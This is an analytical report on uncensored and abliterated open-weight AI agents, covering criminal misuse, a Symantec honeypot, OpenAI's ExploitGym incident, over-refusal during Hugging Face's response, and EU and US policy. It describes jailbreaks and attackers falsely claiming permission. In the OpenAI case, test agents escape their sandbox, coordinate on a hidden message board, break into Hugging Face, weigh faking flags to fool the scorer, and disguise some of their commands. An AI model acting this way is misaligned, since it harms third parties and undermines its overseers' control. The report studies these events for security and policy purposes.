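Earlier research by Talos, Cisco's security research group, found criminals using uncensored, jailbroken and specially built models, according to a summary on Zawya. Talos also found criminals connecting models to tools that scan for weaknesses, check stolen data and set up servers. The summary doesn't establish how often the models connected to tools were uncensored.

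PromptLock, a ransomware program that ran on an open-weight model, caused alarm in 2025 but turned out to be a university research prototype. It is evidence that such a program is feasible, but it should be counted as a laboratory experiment rather than a real attack.

### Attackers who leave the safety tuning in place

Most of the attackers whose conversations with AI models have come to light did not need an uncensored model. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes logs that Talos recovered from attackers' machines, which ran programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Usually the attacker just claimed to have permission and the model complied, and Talos saw no sophisticated tricks. In one case, a model objected to helping someone attack websites by flooding them with traffic, but only after it had helped build the tools.

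One attacker in the logs gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which did the job without refusing. This gives a rough comparison of the two versions, but Biasini's brief account leaves open whether the model was open-weight and whether it used tools or only wrote text.

The commercial models that Talos observed seem much more compliant than those in the BOSSAI case. They may have been different models, but the attackers also behaved differently. The attackers in the Talos logs claimed to have permission, while the BOSSAI operator gave no proof of permission when asked. Acronis notes that nobody knows how the models would have reacted to a forged contract. The operator might have got a better agent by lying to a commercial model than by using an abliterated one.

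Results also depended on the attacker's skill. Biasini reports that novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked but couldn't improve or update them, while experts got sophisticated results. Cyberwarzone describes an attacker of limited skill who used DeepSeek to plan attacks and Claude for other parts of the operation, and who abandoned any target with decent defences. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but this attacker used them as a service, and there is no sign that anyone had altered them.

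Other attackers use models that belong to somebody else. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 the security company Symantec put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's software found it and sent it full instructions, with about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The job was to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

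The instructions also contained a long jailbreak, so the attackers expected the models to still refuse some requests. They could not edit the weights of a commercial model they used through someone else's account, and with a jailbreak they didn't have to prepare their own model. Stolen access also meant that the victim paid for the usage and the attackers didn't risk bans on their own accounts.

The experiment shows what the attackers intended, but not whether a real model would have followed their instructions, because the decoy had no model behind it. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but this is not a count of AI-driven attacks, since most of the requests only checked for AI services, tried stolen keys or looked for exposed files.

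People who have a model's weights don't always change them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on hacker forums discussed how to get around the limits on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. Some found that very basic jailbreaks were enough. For them, the main benefit of open weights was privacy.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented attack of 2026 began in a test at OpenAI and involved no criminal. In July, the company was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent received a known flaw in a program and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but they could install software through a shared package service.

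Two closed models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to the safety research group Redwood Research. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products.

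OpenAI traces the trouble to May in its incident report. Agents in training discovered that they could leave one another notes in the package service, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

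The agents' activity knocked the service offline on July 4. OpenAI then found the intrusion, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, the agents started a new message board by another method.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

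On July 9, an agent got past the network limits and reached the internet. Other agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have triggered this. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to OpenAI, the agents went looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

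Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They decided against using this method because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. If they are right, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

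The investigation was independent but had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read much of the material. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated showed agents disguising some of their own commands. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version, although the researchers say that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

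### Weak containment

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, after a separate alarm about activity on its internal systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The June 27 alarm is the most striking because responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board, but still let the run continue.

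Nobody outside OpenAI had the models' weights, and nobody had made an uncensored derivative, though some accounts make the models sound uncensored. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, for example, reports that OpenAI had switched off their safety guardrails. OpenAI says the safeguards were reduced, and most of those it lists as missing are outside the weights. The research model may also have had less safety training than a released model, since OpenAI says its research is often done without such training.

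OpenAI later tested what the missing safeguards might have done. When it ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test setup. If they hold up, safeguards outside the model made a very large difference without any change to the weights.

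OpenAI also found that its usual classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence of the classifiers' usefulness, because the models were assigned to attack software. A filter that blocked the whole assignment would have prevented both the break-in and the test.

Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case involved unrequested damage rather than misuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An operator who gave a similarly capable open-weight model the same permitted work in the same sandbox would run much the same risk, whether or not the model's ability to refuse requests had been removed.

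### Refusals during the response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language models helped the company spot the break-in by sorting its security alerts. The company then needed agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models involved.

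Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Its agents took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems.

The model was almost certainly the stock version. Hugging Face identifies it as zai-org/GLM-5.2, the name of Z.ai's own release, and mentions no modification. An abliterated copy would normally carry the name of whoever altered it. The later technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also uses the zai-org name.

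Hugging Face credits the Chinese model only with the analysis, and doesn't seem to have modified anything, but some news coverage differs. CBS News presents the episode as an example of the benefits of being able to modify open-weight models. Fortune (2026) credits the model with detecting the attack, and a TechRadar headline credits it with containing the attack.

This over-refusal was serious because the company was trying to find out what intruders had stolen. But the refusals may have come as much from filters around the commercial models as from the models' own training. The stock GLM-5.2 did the work, so an uncensored derivative would have added little except the need to trust another publisher. The case is a good argument for having an open-weight model ready, but it only weakly supports removing the model's refusals.

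Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and vet a capable model they can run on their own servers. It adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Cisco Talos also complains about restrictive models, calling their effect on incident response a "safety penalty".

Providers can also relax their restrictions for defenders they have vetted. TechRadar reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for this, Trusted Access, after the break-in. Such a programme is much less useful to a small firm that has never applied and discovers an intruder outside working hours. The episode also set off a dispute over whether governments should restrict open-weight models.

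### Which cases come to light

The table grades the main cases by the four questions.

| Case | Open-weight? | Safety tuning removed? | Acted through tools? | Did removal make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Yes, for the local models | Yes | Yes | Probably, but its share of the harm is unknown |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Probably | Not reported | Yes | No evidence |
| Attacker in the Talos logs who switched models | Unknown | Yes, or never present | Unknown | Yes, for one task |
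| Pro-ISIS chat room | Unknown | The user claimed so | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Symantec's decoy | Any model the attackers could reach | No, they used a jailbreak | Intended to | Does not apply |
| Hugging Face break-in | No | No, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards | Yes | Does not apply |
| Hugging Face's response | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes | Does not apply |

Only BOSSAI clearly has a yes in the first three columns. Such attacks may be more common than this suggests, because investigators are much more likely to find out about misuse of closed models. For example, CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could see this and ban the accounts because it runs the service.

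The Talos logs have a similar bias. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers used mostly closed models, but Talos studied traces left by cloud-based AI programs, so it was bound to find many closed models. It also saw only attackers who had carelessly left their logs exposed. A careful attacker running an uncensored model on a private machine would not appear in a provider's records or in a collection like this one.

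Victims usually can't tell what kind of model an attacker used. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the intruder's model might be a jailbroken hosted one or an unrestricted open-weight one, but it was neither. According to Help Net Security, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, later listed signs that the intruder was an AI agent, such as repeating steps that had already worked and following a brilliant move with a pointless command. Such signs can distinguish an agent from a person, but they don't show whether the agent's model would have refused anything.

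Other biases have the opposite effect. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, forum members boast, and stories about an AI with no limits attract more readers than stories about guessed passwords. Successful refusals also rarely become public. BOSSAI is an unusual case because Acronis could examine the operator's whole setup, including the requests that models had refused.

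Investigators who recover an attacker's machine could make future reports more useful by recording which model file was on it and comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the developer's release. They could also note what the attacker tried first. A log in which a stock model refuses a task and a modified version of it then completes the task would be much stronger evidence than a report that an attacker had used "uncensored AI".

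## Responsibility and policy

Several people and companies may handle an uncensored model before it runs an agent. A developer trains the original, someone else removes its refusals, a website such as Hugging Face distributes the modified copy, a hosting company may rent it out, and an operator connects it to a mailbox or a bank account. The European Union has detailed rules for the developer, but they barely apply to the person who removes the refusals.

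### The original developer

A developer has the most control before release, when it can filter the training data, test a modified copy and decide whether to publish the weights. Afterwards it can do little except rely on people to obey the licence.

The EU's main law here is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

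The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act's obligations for these models. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission classifies models mainly by training compute, the number of elementary calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train them. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A model with one billion parameters can reach that level, so the rules cover most models that could run an agent.

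For most of these models, the duties are largely paperwork, and none requires a model to refuse anything. The provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a model and supplies it under their own name) must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the documentation requirement if the provider releases the model free of charge under an open-source licence.

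The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties.

A developer can argue to the Commission that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in this group, but can't use the model's safeguards as grounds. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer has to keep assessing. This approach suits open-weight models well, because someone can remove a model's refusals without removing its capabilities.

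Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would end only the official downloads. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The stricter duties mostly don't apply to smaller models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each training token. By that rule, a 14-billion-parameter model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after training on about 120 trillion tokens, an enormous amount for its size. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but a less capable model can still run an agent that sends false invoices.

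Developers can also try to control who gets the weights. The Commission accepts that a model can keep the open-source exemption even if its developer checks users' identities or its licence prohibits uses that would seriously endanger the public. But the licence must also let users share the model, so someone who has passed an identity check can lawfully give a copy to someone who hasn't.

A licence that banned the removal of refusals might not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, because the European Commission expects anyone to be free to alter the model. This gives developers an odd incentive to allow the removal, although a developer that lost the exemption would only have to produce some extra documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

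### The person who removes the refusals

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one and take on a provider's duties. In the European Commission's view, this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Removing refusals takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If the number of parameters stays the same, the modifier would have to train on at least a third as much data as the original developer did to reach that level.

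O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, so the threshold for those models would be about 183 billion. Attempts to teach them the biology that had been filtered out used 300 million tokens, about 600 times too few to reach it. Making a model stop refusing takes much less training than that, and one method, abliteration, requires none.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. For a model with 8 billion parameters and no systemic risk, the threshold is reached after nearly 700 billion tokens of new training.

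The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission designed the compute threshold to spare thousands of harmless adaptations. Compute is a sensible measure of how much new material a model has learned, but it is poorly suited to detecting lost safeguards because removing them takes so little compute.

A lawyer could still argue that the compute test is only indicative, and that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. However, the Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Since original providers know that people remove refusals, they seem to keep the duty to plan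 for it.

Even if a modifier became a provider, the duties would usually be light. For an ordinary model, they would cover only the modification, and the open-source exemption could remove most of the documentation requirements. However, the modifier of a model with systemic risk would have the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

The Act may not apply to hobbyists at all. It covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving them away. A company that publishes a free derivative to attract customers would probably be covered, but someone who uploads one as a weekend project might not be.

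### An EU ban that mentions refusal training

One new EU rule comes closer to requiring refusals. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Under the preamble, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The preamble's list of possible safeguards includes refusal training, cleaning the training data, filtering content and detecting abuse.

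Providers must also account for foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". Rewording a prompt is clearly not a significant technical modification. Abliteration is harder to classify. It changes the weights, but WXXI News reports that it can take only a few minutes with the right program. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether "significant" refers to a modification's effect or to the effort it takes.

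If people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example. A developer that can't reach private copies may therefore have to do less than a company that runs the system itself.

For users, the ban depends on purpose. Someone who does lawful work with an uncensored model does not violate it, even if the system's provider should have added safeguards. However, the ban has little relevance to most of the harmful agent tasks in the experiments, such as bribery and blackmail.

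### Hubs and hosting companies

A model hub can remove a file, label it or restrict who downloads it. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the person who developed it and uploaded it to the hub, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties for the thousands of uncensored models on its site.

WXXI News, citing the International AI Safety Report, notes that Hugging Face is able to restrict who gets a model that somebody trained expressly to do harm. But thousands of abliterated models were still on the site in May 2026, so it evidently didn't remove models just for lacking refusals. That is defensible, because the same model could be used to write malware or to help a security team, and no one can tell from the file which use it will have.

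A hosting company has more control than a hub because it runs the model. It can refuse customers, screen requests and close accounts, none of which a hub can do once someone has downloaded a file. But Abliteration.ai leaves moderation to its customers and, as SC Media reports, has no robust identity checks.

The AI Act does little to close this gap. A hosting company that removes a model's refusals doesn't become the model's provider, for the reasons above. If it builds the model into a product, such as a chat website, it may have duties as the provider of an AI system. But the duties for general-purpose models don't require it to know who its customers are.

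### The agent's operator

The operator decides what the agent can reach, whether a person approves its actions and which model it uses. Using an agent to commit fraud is fraud whatever the model, so the harder legal questions concern agents that cause harm by accident or after being hijacked.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Cloud Security Alliance warned that the law on autonomous systems was unsettled around the world. According to Help Net Security, the alliance expects organisations to risk liability for negligence if they run agents without strict governance, a documented purpose and meaningful human oversight. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled their dispute when Hugging Face joined OpenAI's access programme for defenders, so the case didn't establish who should pay for a similar break-in.

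It is also unclear whether choosing an uncensored model would count as negligence. Suppose a firm's agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's contract and sends money to the wrong account. Whoever lost the money could argue that a careful firm would have chosen a model that still had its refusals. The firm could reply that stock models follow such instructions too, and that no experiment has shown its model to be worse. It would be much easier to criticise the firm for lacking a payment limit or approval step, which it could have added and which would probably have prevented the loss.

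### The American debate

In late April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, held a demonstration of abliterated models for members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available some of the software was on "kind of the black market", WXXI News reports. A well-known website openly lists thousands of these models, so they are easier to obtain than Ogles implied, and legislators know which company to talk to.

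By July, the federal debate had moved to other problems. According to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, lawmakers alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face had proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. The Trump administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

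None of these measures would do much about uncensored agents. A kill switch might have stopped OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI was running them, but someone who runs a model privately can leave it out. A ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, but it would not have affected the lone operator in the BOSSAI case.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

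Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. CNA reported that day that about two dozen companies and groups had signed. PPC Land put the number at 77 three days later, and by 3 August it was more than 270. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI signed later and that Anthropic did not sign.

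The signatories argue that open weights let more people use AI, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they think a ban is the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models that are just as good. They add that closed models can fail too, in ways that outsiders can't see.

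Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on the Anthropic website on 27 July, denying that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using the models would not affect the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

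Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who benefits from wide access to powerful models. He thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more than defenders in some fields. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended.

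The signatories could reply that a mandatory test is also a restriction, and that small developers may find it harder to pass than large ones. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei's best answer is that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so waiting for demonstrated harm means acting too late. He also exempts small developers' less capable models, which removes much of the burden.

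Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that runs open models, and one of them, Venice, sells access to an uncensored model. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. Amodei's examples better fit the few fields where a single misuse could be catastrophic, while the letter more accurately describes ordinary business and security work.

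Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models gave the signatories a strong example. The law firm Mishcon de Reya goes further, arguing that restricting the defenders' tools adds almost no safety if the attackers include states, insiders or a laboratory testing its own models with refusals off. This is persuasive for those attackers, but it doesn't apply to less skilled criminals, who use whatever model is available and may give up when it refuses.

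Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular program for removing refusals, has a more basic objection than the companies do. He objects to a few firms deciding what is acceptable, and he told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". He has a point, because large developers can run their own models without refusals, as OpenAI did in its tests, but their customers usually can't.

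Weidmann also compares an AI model to a search engine. The comparison works better for a chatbot than for an agent, which could choose a blackmail victim, write the email and collect the money, while a search engine can only return a page about blackmail. A person can accept his argument about free access to information and still want limits on agents.

### Marginal risk in agents

Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. An uncensored model adds little if a criminal could do the same damage with a search engine and a few hours, but it is hard to decide which tools to compare the model with.

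Suppose a fraudster with an uncensored agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts. The other figures in this table are invented too.

| Alternative | Successes in 100 attempts | Added by the uncensored agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | 5 | 45 |
| A closed model, after falsely claiming permission | 35 | 15 |
| The stock version of the same model | 40 | 10 |
| An uncensored model that is already public | 48 | 2 |

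Someone who wants to show that uncensored agents are dangerous can cite the figure of 45, which compares using the agent with working by hand. Someone defending a new release can cite the figure of 2, which compares it with the existing uncensored model. The comparison with working by hand is right for judging the danger of agents in general, but most of the 45 comes from the agent's skills rather than its missing refusals. Comparing the uncensored model with the stock version isolates the effect of removing refusals, which is small for models that already refuse little as agents, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison with the existing uncensored model is the fairest for deciding whether to publish another.

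Comparing each release with the last can still hide the slow increase that OpenAI's researchers warned about. If ten releases in a row each add two successes, the fraudster ends up with 20 more successes, although no single release looked important.

Success rates also leave out volume. Suppose a person working by hand sends 20 fraudulent messages a day and deceives one recipient in 100, or one every five days. An agent that sends 2,000 messages a day and deceives only one recipient in 200 deceives ten people a day. Measured by successes per message, the agent would seem half as dangerous as the person, although it deceives 50 times as many people. Spam filters might catch much of the agent's mail, but a test of single messages wouldn't measure that either.

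The marginal risk of an uncensored model can change even if the model doesn't, because it depends on how much help attackers can get from other models. Attackers in the logs Talos recovered often got help from commercial models just by claiming to have permission. If providers start checking such claims, those attackers will have more reason to switch to uncensored models, and the marginal risk of those models will rise. Better safeguards on closed models would still help, but the number of blocked requests would overstate the benefit because some attackers would switch.

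The same reasoning applies to benefits. Hugging Face's investigation counts towards the marginal benefit of open weights, but hardly towards that of removing refusals.

Marginal risk also depends on how quickly the targets can adapt. A company can repair a software flaw once someone finds it, and an open model may help it do so. Teaching every accounts clerk to distrust a convincing email takes much longer. Amodei's worry that attackers have the advantage in biology may therefore also apply to everyday fraud, though each case would do far less damage.

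### Tests before release and staged release

Mandatory testing would bind developers, who are few and identifiable and who control the irreversible decision to release the weights. It would leave out people who modify the models. It would also happen only once, and a later harness could make the same weights much more capable than they were when tested.

For open-weight models, the tests would have to include a version without refusals, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. Amodei doesn't specify this in his post, or what result should stop a release. The EU takes a similar approach by disregarding safeguards when it classifies models.

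Testing is best suited to rare and severe dangers, so even good tests would leave out much of what agents do. Amodei's proposal would focus on cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and exempt less capable models. Few regulators would block a model for being able to write a blackmail email and send a payment, since any competent office assistant needs the same skills.

A testing requirement has to cover developers in other countries, or users can download an untested model from abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and include China, and thinks some cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Agreement on everyday hacking seems less likely, since governments themselves hack.

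In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, or gives the weights to a few vetted users, and publishes the weights later. For agents, hosting is more useful than giving weights to vetted users, because the developer can see what people try to make the agents do while it can still change or withdraw the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, companies also get time to repair their systems before the weights are public.

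Staged release binds the same developers as testing does, and its protection ends when the weights become public. If vetted users get the weights first, a single leak can end that protection early. A three-month delay would help a company that installs updates promptly, but it wouldn't help much against fraud, because the people targeted have no update to install.

### Rules for hubs and hosts

A model hub could remove uncensored models, hide them from searches or ask for identification before a download. These rules would restrict uploaders and casual users, who mostly go where the files are easiest to find. They would also cover the many derivative models whose makers regulators are unlikely to pursue individually.

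Takedowns would have less effect on a determined operator, who needs only one copy from anywhere. Weidmann is already working to keep his program available if hubs take abliterated models down, according to WXXI News. Anyone with a program like his and a stock model can make a new abliterated model, so takedowns would mainly make getting one slower and less convenient, which may be enough to deter some would-be scammers.

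A ban based on names would be easy to avoid and would also catch models that security teams use. Hubs could start with models that people advertise for crime, which have little legitimate use. They could also require uploaders to name the parent model and describe their changes. This would help honest operators know what they are installing, although uploaders could lie.

Checks by hosting companies look more promising for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A host could verify customers' identities and screen requests with a classifier, allowing verified security firms more freedom. This would restrict customers who need rented hardware, including some capable attackers, but not people running small models on laptops or groups that can afford their own machines.

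Classifiers would have to judge the agent's tool calls as well as its messages, since a request to transfer money can look innocent. They would also reintroduce over-refusal at the host. Customers of an uncensored service pay to avoid that, so a host that adds strict checks on its own could lose business to one that doesn't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among hosts in the same country, but some customers might move to hosts abroad.

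An identity check would be less likely than a classifier to block legitimate work. It wouldn't stop a harmful request, but it would make an attacker use stolen or false identity documents and give investigators a lead. To provide that lead, the host would have to keep some records, which conflicts with the promise of privacy that attracts customers to services such as Abliteration.ai.

### Liability and access for defenders

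Liability would restrain operators that have money and a reputation to lose. A firm that had to pay for damage its agent caused would have a reason to set spending limits, keep logs and test a modified model before using it. The rule would not need to mention uncensored models. If removing refusals makes an agent more dangerous, insurers could charge more to cover it once someone has measured the added risk.

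Anonymous criminals would ignore such a rule, since they are already breaking other laws. Liability could also fall on people who modify models or the hubs that host them, but a victim would have to show that the missing refusals made a difference. That would be difficult because stock models often carry out the same tasks, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

Unlike the other proposals, trusted access loosens restrictions for a vetted group. Defenders get a closed model that refuses less, and the provider can still see how they use it. This doesn't directly restrict attackers, but if honest security teams have a good alternative, tighter rules on uncensored models would do less harm to legitimate work.

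A hosted service can't meet every defender's needs, because some evidence, such as the stolen credentials in Hugging Face's log, is safer on the defender's own servers. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to promote models and harnesses that defenders can inspect and run themselves, Help Net Security reports. A developer could offer vetted defenders an open-weight version with fewer refusals, so they would not have to trust one modified by someone they don't know. The developer would have to accept that this version might leak.

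### Rules that apply whatever the model

A government can also control what an agent needs from the outside world. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI asked the US Congress to require screening of sales of synthetic materials that someone could use to make biological weapons. A seller can check an order without knowing whether a person, a stock model or an uncensored model placed it.

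Such a rule binds sellers, who are much easier to find than people running models at home. It works only where an attack depends on something scarce, and it fails if a supplier abroad doesn't check. For fraud, the nearest equivalent is a bank delaying the first payment to a new account, which would slow payment of the dishonest clerk's invoices even if no other controls remained. It would also slow payments for the great majority of the bank's customers, who have done nothing wrong.
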